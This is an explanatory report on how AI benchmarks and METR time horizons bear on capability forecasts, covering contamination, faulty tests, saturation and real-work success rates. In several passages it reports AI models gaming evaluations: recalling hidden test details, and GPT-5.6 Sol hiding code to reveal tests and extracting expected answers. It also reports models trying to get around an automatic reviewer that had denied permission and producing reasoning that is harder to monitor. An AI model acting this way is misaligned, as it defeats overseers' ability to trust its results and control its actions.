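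A new version of a benchmark can also change the scoring rule. OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has 108 much longer tasks. *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan, 2026) reports that the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, and that Claude Opus 4.7 averages 318 tool calls per task, against about 30 on the original. Epoch AI counts a task as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint. The benchmark also has a partial score, the average share of checkpoints passed. Steel.dev, which tracks the results, lists a best full-completion rate of 32%, while partial scores have passed 75%.

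Small failure rates at each checkpoint can produce a gap of that size. An agent that passes each of ten checkpoints 90% of the time, independently, has an average partial score of 90% but completes only 35% of tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic both report partial scores in their launch tables, and Anthropic's figure for Fable 5.2 is 89.3% on a slightly later version of the benchmark. Anyone who reads that figure as the share of office tasks an agent can finish will forecast reliable computer use too early.

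Test makers also tend to choose questions that current models fail, which exaggerates the next rise in scores. Suppose a team collects 1,000 questions and model A answers 600 of them correctly. The team discards those and publishes the other 400, so A scores 0%. Model B would also have answered 600 of the original questions correctly, but not all the same ones. It answers 120 of the published 400 correctly and scores 30%. Scores have risen by 30 points without any progress, and a straight line through the two scores reaches 90% two models later.

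HLE is susceptible to this effect because its makers set out to write a test that no current model could solve. In February 2025, an investment analyst quoted in Fortune (2025) thought models could saturate it within 12 months, but a year later the top score was 48%.

Epoch AI's successor to FrontierMath uses previously unsolved problems. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and three days. According to Epoch AI, people or AI models had solved 17 of the problems by late October 2026. Models can't have memorized solutions that didn't exist when their training data ended, but a forecaster has no human score to compare them with and can't know how many of the problems are solvable.

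### How scores come apart from ability

A model can do well on a test because the answers were in its training data. SWE-bench Verified is especially prone to this problem because its bugs and fixes come from public code that many AI developers use for training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using GPT-5 to try to extract memorized details from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. All three models reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

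OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description never mentioned, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release history. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, about as much as the record had risen over the preceding six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. If leaks inflate a score by that amount, a forecaster may credit models with about half a year of progress that they haven't made.

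The tasks were almost impossible because their tests were faulty. Experienced engineers checked 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a function name that the task description left out, while others checked for features it didn't request. The 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no inside knowledge should level off near 84%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, so it failed only 15 tasks and passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. Good guesses at function names may explain some of these passes, but memorization of the published fixes probably explains more.

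FrontierMath had wrong answers and badly stated problems on a larger scale. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an audit that addressed "small but critical errors" in 42% of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists the changes, which affected 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4. If no model could score on those 19, the highest possible score was 62%, and a record of 38% was already about 61% of that maximum. In the earlier example, where a score climbs from 10% to 50% in a year, using 38% instead of 61% makes a forecast about five months late.

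Developers can also train models for a particular kind of test without leaking its answers. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) notes that GPT-4's training included data from MATH and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One way to look for the effect is to test models on new questions of the same kind. OpenAI did this with ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, by building a second version from flaws of the previous three months.

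| Model | Original ExploitBench | Recent flaws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |

The recent flaws may be harder to exploit, so familiarity with the old ones may not explain the whole drop. But Astra did about 1.3 times as well as Sol on the old flaws and seven times as well on the recent ones, so the original test understated the improvement between the two models. A forecaster using that test could have overestimated what Sol could do in practice and then missed most of the improvement that followed.

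A similar check on FrontierMath found no clear effect. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has most of its solutions, but Epoch AI withholds some. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the shared problems and 42% of the withheld ones in Tiers 1–3. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the shared problems and 55% of the withheld ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, but Epoch AI withholds only 20 Tier 4 problems, so the Tier 4 comparison could have detected only a large effect.

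### What the questions are about

A test gives no direct information about skills it leaves out, even if its answer key is perfect. Prandi and colleagues measured what benchmarks leave out by comparing them with the EU's code of practice for AI developers. The code lists 13 capabilities, such as offensive cyber skills, that can contribute to severe risks. It also lists nine propensities, or harmful tendencies, such as discriminatory bias.

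The researchers collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks: MMLU, HLE, a set of reasoning puzzles called BIG-Bench Hard, and tests of common sense, truthfulness and social bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each question with every capability and propensity it tested. To check the labels, the researchers compared them with experts' labels for a sample of 597 questions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

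| Capability in the EU code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Long-horizon planning | 851 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Controlling physical systems | 277 |
| Offensive cyber skills | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| AI research and development | 0 |

Most of the questions fell under the tendency to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact. That category includes ordinary exam questions that a model could get wrong, so it is less informative than it sounds.

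The size of the collection is also misleading. MMLU contributes 115,700 questions, although the test has about 14,000. The larger number matches the full download, which includes nearly 100,000 practice questions from other exams. Removing the practice questions could not raise any count, so the three counts of zero would stay at zero.

The choice of benchmarks explains some of the gaps. Prandi and colleagues excluded coding and mathematics tests because they saw little direct connection to safety, yet AI research and cyberattacks both depend heavily on code. Their final six benchmarks left out SWE-bench, which was in their starting pool, and SecureBio, which both OpenAI and Anthropic had used. They also acknowledge that they didn't cover the specialized, often confidential evaluations that groups such as METR run for developers. Their result therefore describes the benchmarks that developers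 commonly reported in 2025, and doesn't show that nobody was testing for these skills.

Newer tests fill part of the gap. Anthropic's launch table for Fable 5.2 covers cyberattack, simulated robotics and remote work, and METR now has an index of skills relevant to AI research. OpenAI tests internally whether a model tries to get around an automatic reviewer that has denied it permission. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 0.29% of cases and Astra never did. This test measures inclination, so a model that could evade oversight but didn't try would also score zero. When OpenAI explicitly asked the models to evade monitoring, Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's.

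Public data still covers self-replication poorly, and TakeoverBench's chart for it is long out of date. Many of the newer tests can't show an industry-wide trend because only one company runs them. Anthropic's table does include scores for more than one company on CyScenarioBench, a cyberattack test, but the tasks are different for each lab.

### Whether a flawed test can still track progress

In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) make the broader case against relying on such scores. The team, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticize benchmarks and sorted the problems into nine groups. One of their main concerns is construct validity. They also object to the focus on text and one-time tests, since people and other software interact with AI models after release. HLE's makers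 accept part of this criticism. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) quotes them as saying that a high score "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities".

The review establishes that these complaints are common. Eriksson and colleagues started from well-cited critiques, followed the citations, and kept papers whose main purpose was to criticize benchmarks. That is a sensible way to catalogue problems, but the review doesn't estimate how many benchmarks have serious flaws or how far those flaws shift a forecast date.

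A flawed test can still track progress if its flaws stay constant, just as a bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high still shows weight gain. The FrontierMath correction is good evidence for this. After Epoch AI dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, all the scores were higher, but the ranking of the models was similar.

However, a fixed share of impossible tasks lowers scores more as models improve. If 16% of a test's tasks are impossible, a model that can do 20% of the sound tasks loses about 3 points, while one that can do 95% loses more than 15. This flattens the trend, and a forecaster who mistakes it for a real slowdown will predict later dates. On SWE-bench Verified, leaked solutions then raised scores. The errors that can be estimated from these two benchmarks are roughly half a year in each direction, much less than the error from assuming that a model with an expert-level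 exam score can do an expert's work.

The conditions of a test can also change. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly after Epoch improved its setup for the benchmark in February 2026. Epoch's default chart now omits the earlier results, because a line through both sets would show progress that came from the change in setup. Access to tools matters too, and Claude Fable 5 scored 57% on HLE without tools and 65% with them.

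Safeguards can have an even larger effect. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Vals AI tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, with an older Claude model answering any question that Fable 5 refused. The combined score was 93%, but it fell to 56% when Vals AI counted the refusals as failures. A forecaster who added the lower score to the trend would conclude that models had become much worse at science, when the drop came only from refusals. The forecaster would then predict misuse too late, because somebody who got past the safeguards would have access to knowledge that the lower score doesn't reflect.

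## Tests of agents on long tasks

Exam questions and single bug fixes can't show whether an agent would keep working toward its goal through days of work. METR's time horizon, the best-known attempt to measure this, expresses an agent's ability in hours of human labor. METR researchers, including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), introduced it because it was unclear what rising benchmark scores meant in the real world.

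### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shorter tasks, looking up a fact online, takes a person about four minutes, and the longest take up to 30 hours. Every task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR then pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they have about five years of relevant experience on average. About four people usually attempt each task (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, which gives slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average does. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours,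 the task counts as a two-hour task, although the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid human time and uses an expert's estimate instead.

Next, the agent attempts each task six times, with a limit on how long it can run and how much text it can produce. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a curve to the agent's results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

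Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and p is the agent's chance of completing it. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the values of t at which p is 0.5 and 0.8. The table shows the curve for an invented agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6.

| Human time for the task | Agent's chance of success |
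|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

This agent fails a fifth of the tasks that take a person 24 minutes but completes a seventh of those that take 16 hours, or two working days. The two horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so they are not separate measurements. If the agent improved only on the 16-hour tasks, the fitted curve would become flatter, and the agent's 80% horizon could fall even though it had not got worse at any task.

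### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a human expert would need for a task. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go where a person would build it up by trial and error. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original set of tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

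METR's human times also come from contractors who see each task for the first time, much as a freelancer would. An employee who knows the code might finish in a fraction of the time, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

Above all, an agent can't be trusted with every task shorter than its 50% horizon. In a January 2026 METR note on the method's limits, one of the original paper's main authors points out that some jobs are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. Nobody has measured horizons at that level. The note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

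### From minutes to a working week

When the March 2025 paper came out, the best models had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. Ziegler and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster from 2024. In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of the tests, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The table gives some of the estimates from version 1.1. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 came a few weeks later and appears in Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

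| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
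| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

On November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update, with far longer tasks than before and some more open-ended ones. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the longest tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

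The doubling time depends heavily on where the trend starts, so its fall from seven months to 3.6 does not necessarily mean that progress suddenly accelerated.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between the two later figures for version 1.1. So it fits the pace METR had already measured by January and doesn't on its own show that horizons grew faster during 2026.

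Forecasts depend heavily on the starting year chosen for the trend. Opus 4.5's horizon would have to double five times to reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. That would take 32 months at the pace since 2019, 21 months at the pace since 2023 and under 15 months at the pace since 2024. Anyone who kept using the seven-month doubling time after growth sped up would have predicted a date up to a year and a half too late.

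Some of the apparent speed-up came from the new tasks, though. METR had added 73 tasks and removed 15. On the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering the estimates for old models and raising them for new ones makes the trend steeper, even though the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, which can happen when people choose tasks without a strict rule for what to include.

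### Running out of hard tasks

Time-horizon tests can saturate, as exams do. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, even the expanded set of tasks was nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The interval for Opus 4.6 shows how much this can affect a forecast. If horizons double every four months and the model's true horizon was 66 hours, a forecast that started from the 12-hour estimate would be ten months late. If the true horizon was about five hours, the forecast would be almost five months early. So a forecaster who knew the doubling time exactly could still be wrong by most of a year because they didn't know the models' current horizons.

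Cheating makes the time horizons of the strongest models even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had run with its standard agent setup. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would face. In another, the model extracted source code describing the expected answer. METR said the resulting time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such runs. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, which makes forecasts of dangerous capabilities too early. If they are counted as failures, forecasts can be too late, since a model that finds a shortcut might also have been able to complete the task without cheating.

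Before the tests saturated, critics worried that they had too few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the original version, points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the latest models, so one or two extra successes noticeably lengthened a model's horizon. Most of these tasks were machine-learning problems and hacking puzzles, which AI companies deliberately train for. The author therefore doubts that the trend carries over to other work.

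That is a fair objection to using the horizon as a measure of AI in general. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because the companies' training improves the skill that worries forecasters. METR accepts a version of the objection for all of its tasks in its note. Developers can use any task that a program can grade to train a model by reinforcement learning, and test makers would struggle to write gradable tasks more realistic than the ones companies already train on. Horizons on such tasks probably overstate what agents can do in other kinds of work, so forecasts for that work based on them would give dates that are too early.

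### How far errors in the human times matter

METR's calculation treats the time humans take on each task as exactly known, although most tasks have only a few timed attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with this uncertainty included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a failure after six hours suggests that the task takes longer than six hours. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

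An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, so it doesn't change the doubling time. If horizons double every four months, an error of a factor of 2.3, or about 1.2 doublings, shifts a forecast date by roughly five months, however far ahead that date is. A 10% error in the doubling time has a larger effect on longer forecasts, shifting the date by two months over five doublings and four months over ten.

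Errors that affect only the long tasks distort forecasts more. METR timed people on five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in version 1.1, and estimated the rest. GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 are about seven and a half doublings apart. If the long tasks take half as long as METR estimated, one of those doublings never happened, the true doubling time is about 15% longer, and forecasts are too early. According to METR's note, Tom Cunningham pointed out that errors of this kind could distort the measured acceleration of 2025.

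ErnestScribbler raises a possible bias in the other direction. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, though the public data aren't enough to confirm this or rule it out. If it did, they would have finished faster than an ordinary professional, so METR's estimates of recent models' horizons would be too short and the true trend would be steeper than the published one.

### Whether every doubling is the same size

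The method also assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line in METR's equation with a flexible curve, shared by all the models, which could rise quickly at some task lengths and slowly at others. They then fitted the curve on some families of tasks and used it to predict the results on the others. Its predictions were more accurate than the straight line's on all 12 of their measures.

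The curve is close to straight except between two and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. For the models in the data, a half-hour task was hardly more difficult than one of a few minutes. Models therefore had to improve much less to extend their horizon from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

This doesn't overturn the trend, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential. Their statistical model also gives each AI model an ability score that doesn't use human time. After they rescaled those scores to fit METR's chart, the scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons. By coincidence, the straight line had smoothed out the flat stretch, so the horizons track general ability on these tasks rather better than they track hours of human work.

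The finding matters more for predicting future progress. Nobody knows how difficulty rises with length for tasks longer than about 30 hours, and a trend fitted to shorter tasks cannot show it. The curve might have another flat stretch. If difficulty hardly rises between 40 and 160 hours, models would pass through two doublings almost at once, and a forecast that allowed four months for each would be about eight months too late. If difficulty rises more steeply there, horizons would stall while the models kept improving at their usual pace, and the same forecast would be too early.

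METR also notes that horizons of those lengths are hard to interpret, because all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last for months involve working with other people. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace somebody for three years with a manager to consult, or that it can complete a three-year project alone, and METR's tasks can't be used to distinguish between these. The note also mentions an argument that horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that could do everything a person can would have no upper limit on its horizon. In one well-known forecasting model, the predicted arrival of fully automated coding can fall anywhere between 2028 and 2050, depending on the strength of this effect.

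### Do agents become less reliable as a task goes on?

A planned cyberattack or independent research can last far longer than anything METR has tested, so some analysts have tried to work out how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. In 2025, Toby Ord proposed the simplest assumption, that the risk is constant for each further hour's worth of work. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through two hours' worth would then have a 25% chance of getting through four. Later analyses found that success falls more slowly than that as tasks get longer, and Ord concluded that agents' failure rates decline during a task. If so, an agent that got through the first day would have good odds for the rest of the week, and long autonomous work might be closer than the 50% horizon suggests.

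Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curve can't support that conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task if it is easy and a half-hour task if it is hard, with a constant risk of failure within each kind. If half of all tasks are hard, the agent completes 58% of one-hour tasks, 39% of three-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks. The decline slows because nearly all the longer tasks it completes are easy ones, not because the agent has become more reliable.

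Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether an agent's risk of failure is constant or grows as it works. If the risk is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a task as to succeed once at a task twice as long. The task length at which two runs have a 50% chance of both succeeding should then be half the ordinary horizon. If the risk grows, the drop is smaller, because doubling the length of a task more than doubles the accumulated risk.

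For all five leading models, the drop on METR's original tasks was smaller than a constant or falling risk would allow, judging by runs from separate batches. On version 1.1, whether this holds depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao cautions that the result rests on several assumptions that the data can't verify, and that it could also arise if human time is only a loose guide to how hard a task is for AI. Settling the matter would take experiments in which agents attempt the same task at several lengths. For now, the evidence doesn't support the hopeful reading, and a forecaster who relies on falling failure rates will probably expect long autonomous work too early.

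Zhao also cites an analysis that requires an agent to succeed in all four of four attempts at a task. The 50% horizon under this standard is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one. If horizons double every four months, models reach a given length under the stricter standard about five months later than in METR's headline figures. Agents are more consistent across attempts than independent coin flips would suggest. This fits Nguyen and Fithian's finding that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were either all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% their baseline curve predicted.

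High-reliability horizons are still less certain than this suggests. Zhao describes another analysis in which accounting for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten, equivalent to more than a year of progress.

### Other kinds of work

METR's main tests cover little beyond software, so its researchers also estimated horizons in other fields. These horizons grew exponentially too, but from very different levels. According to the note on the method's limits, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software. Horizons for visual computer use, where an agent operates programs by looking at the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. In the same note, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, compared with around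 two hours for software. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

The lag for visual computer use is the doubling time multiplied by log₂ of the gap. If horizons double every four months, the lag is 21 months for a 40-fold gap and 27 months for a 100-fold gap, so someone who treated the software horizon as a measure of office work on a screen would have been about two years early. The range is 19 to 24 months with a doubling time of 3.6 months, and 37 to 47 months with a doubling time of seven months.

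This assumes that both horizons double at the same rate. Newer results allow a rough check. GPT-5's software horizon in August 2025 was about two hours on the original tasks, so its horizon for visual computer use was about three minutes if the gap was 40-fold. After 15 months of doubling every four months, the visual computer use horizon would be about 40 minutes. On OSWorld 2.0, the best agent fully completes 32% of tasks, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. If success falls with task length as it does for the invented agent in the first table, the best agent's horizon is also about 40 minutes.

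The match is partly luck, because a gap of 100 would give a prediction of only 16 minutes and the two tests time people differently. But the match gives no sign that computer use has fallen further behind software since 2025, and a steady lag of about two years is a reasonable working assumption.

In some fields the formula can't be applied, because the time a task takes people hardly predicts whether AI can do it. Nguyen and Fithian recount that when METR applied its method to questions about videos, the length of a task for people had little connection with whether models succeeded. They cite a later study that found the same weak connection across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Even within software, according to METR's note, OpenAI found that how much a client had paid for a freelance programming job didn't predict whether a model could do it, though the payment ought to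 reflect the hours involved. The note's author still doesn't know why.

A time horizon therefore describes a model's performance on one collection of tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which calculates horizons for a well-known set of mathematical programming problems, warns that its figures depend on the mix of problems and on which people the models are compared with. It also warns that the fitted curve doesn't explain how a model's reasoning breaks down on harder problems.

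### Judgment

All the horizons so far come from tasks that a program can score. METR's note lists several ways in which these tasks are tidier than real work, and in the original study agents did worse on messier tasks. METR also reports that agents perform substantially worse when people assess the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests, which can all pass even when the code is unusable.

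The November 2026 update also included tasks that depend mainly on judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers rated the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. They did worse at this than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review.

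Accounts of the test-design task conflict. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI designs useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements could be true if a design can pass without being one METR would want to use. Faisal, however, writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. On either account, models were close to the bar in late 2026 and had improved a good deal in a year.

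That improvement is harder to turn into a date. Ratings such as "clearly below" and "borderline above" have no doubling time, and nobody can say how many months separate "borderline above" from work that METR would adopt. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work, and he welcomed the attempt to test it.

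Choosing which experiment to run next also takes judgment, and a model has already beaten experts at it. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. The participants designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments so that programming skill couldn't decide the outcome. Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each problem. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

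The two results concern the same model, and the most likely reason they differ is feedback. An experiment in AI research produces a number within hours or days, and a developer can train a model on thousands of such results. Researchers can tell whether a new test of AI is useful only after others have used it, and they may never all agree on whether a philosophical argument is sound. Newsroom America similarly attributes the lead in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which works best there because a program can check the answers.

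Forecasters should therefore be wary of treating judgment as a single skill that AI lacks. A forecast that added years to the software trend to allow for "taste" would already have been too late for research with measurable results. METR (2026) used both kinds of task when it tested, before release, whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research. The tasks included a speed contest in training a small language model and a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated. The verifiable part of the work may matter most for that threshold, because a company can let its staff choose the problems and still hand over much of the experimenting. An AI working without people would need to choose the problems as well as run the experiments, so a date based on the software horizon alone is more likely to be too early for it.

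## Records of AI at real work

Much of people's work lacks the written instructions and automatic scoring of METR's tasks. In 2026 OpenAI and Google published figures on how well agents do the tasks their own staff give them. Forecasters can now compare METR's time horizons with one measured on real work.

### What researchers hand over, and how often it works

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, released on November 18, 2026, estimates how often coding agents finish research tasks without human intervention. The table gives the main figures, from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

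| Time a person would need | Unaided success, March 2026 | Unaided success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI's earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026), explains how the company began measuring this. OpenAI used records of its research staff's sessions with coding agents, which cover most of the staff's use of them. It grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long each would take a person, and had an AI agent look for evidence of whether each task had succeeded. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI updated the method before November, so the two reports' figures may not be comparable.

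Unlike METR's times, these are estimates rather than measurements of people doing the tasks. The success rates could also be too high, because a researcher who gives up on an agent may leave no clear record of how the task ended, and OpenAI's method would then exclude that failure.

In September OpenAI also announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This can't be compared directly with the 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, which is for agents working alone. In the six months before the September report, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of that length. An agent that needs one correction in a day's work is very useful to a researcher, but the unaided success rate is the relevant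 one for forecasts of AI acting alone.

Success also varied widely by type of task. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

Researchers choose what to delegate, which can bias the averages in either direction. If 40% of delegated tasks are monitoring and the rest are writing that code, the overall success rate is 47%. If staff then learn what agents are good at and raise the share of monitoring to 60%, the rate rises to 57% even though the agents are no better. People may also hand over messier jobs as agents improve, which hides progress. OpenAI saw staff delegating more high-level and longer tasks during 2026, and cautioned that the rise since March doesn't measure a change in capability alone.

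### A gap of 33 times

The writer Ramez Naam (2026) used these figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmarks hugely overstate the length of task that AI can handle. Naam's measure is a ratio of two time horizons, each the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. The first is a benchmark estimate, converted from a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to a METR time horizon. The second is the time horizon of agents working inside the company.

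For the same models, the benchmark horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's, which Naam takes from Google's document on its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam also estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models available on September 1. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

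The formula lag = T × log₂(k) converts the ratios into delays. The table assumes that both horizons double every four months.

| Comparison | Ratio (k) | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, same models | 33 | 20 months |
| Google, same models | 41 | 21 months |
| OpenAI, best models on September 1 | 133 | 28 months |
| Google, best models on September 1 | 177 | 30 months |

Even a 33-fold gap amounts to less than two years of progress if the real horizon keeps pace with the benchmark one.

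Naam argues that the real horizon does not keep pace with the benchmark horizon. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly than METR's trend predicts. To reach today's benchmark horizon, the real horizon has to double about five times. That takes 20 months if each doubling takes four months, and 40 months if each takes eight. In the slower case, each further doubling adds another four months to the lag.

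The table below is a rough check, made by fitting the kind of curve METR uses to the two rows of OpenAI's figures. It takes the middle of each band (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) as the typical task length.

| Internal horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

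The gap between the benchmark and real-work horizons may well be widening at 80% success, as Naam says, but at 50% the real-work horizon is growing nearly as fast as the benchmark one. The 80% estimate is also too fragile to base a date on, because it extends the curve to tasks about ten times shorter than those in the data. If agents had succeeded at 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and its doubling time would fall from 19 months to under eight.

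The 50% row also shows a lag without any formula. OpenAI's agents reached about two hours on real research tasks in October 2026. Models reached that level on METR's tasks between April and August 2025, depending on the version of the test. Performance on real work inside OpenAI was therefore 14 to 18 months behind performance on the benchmark.

### How much of the gap is real

One of the three objections Naam lists to the ratios is that the Epoch index might be the wrong starting point, since it summarizes many tests that have little to do with long tasks. This objection somewhat weakens the larger ratios. In METR's 2025 figures, the 50% horizon was about five times the 80% one, so 26.7 hours at 80% would mean about 130 hours at 50%, or more than three working weeks, but METR's November update put recent models at about one working week. If the index overstates the best models' horizon about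 threefold, the ratio of 133 falls to around 40. The same conversion for the models that OpenAI's staff used gives about 33 hours at 50%, which is close to METR's result, so the ratio of 33 still holds.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies that published data. Anthropic's models now lead the Epoch index, as nostalgebraist points out, and that lead could explain part of the difference between 33 and 133. It can't explain the 33 itself, because that ratio compares two horizons for the same models.

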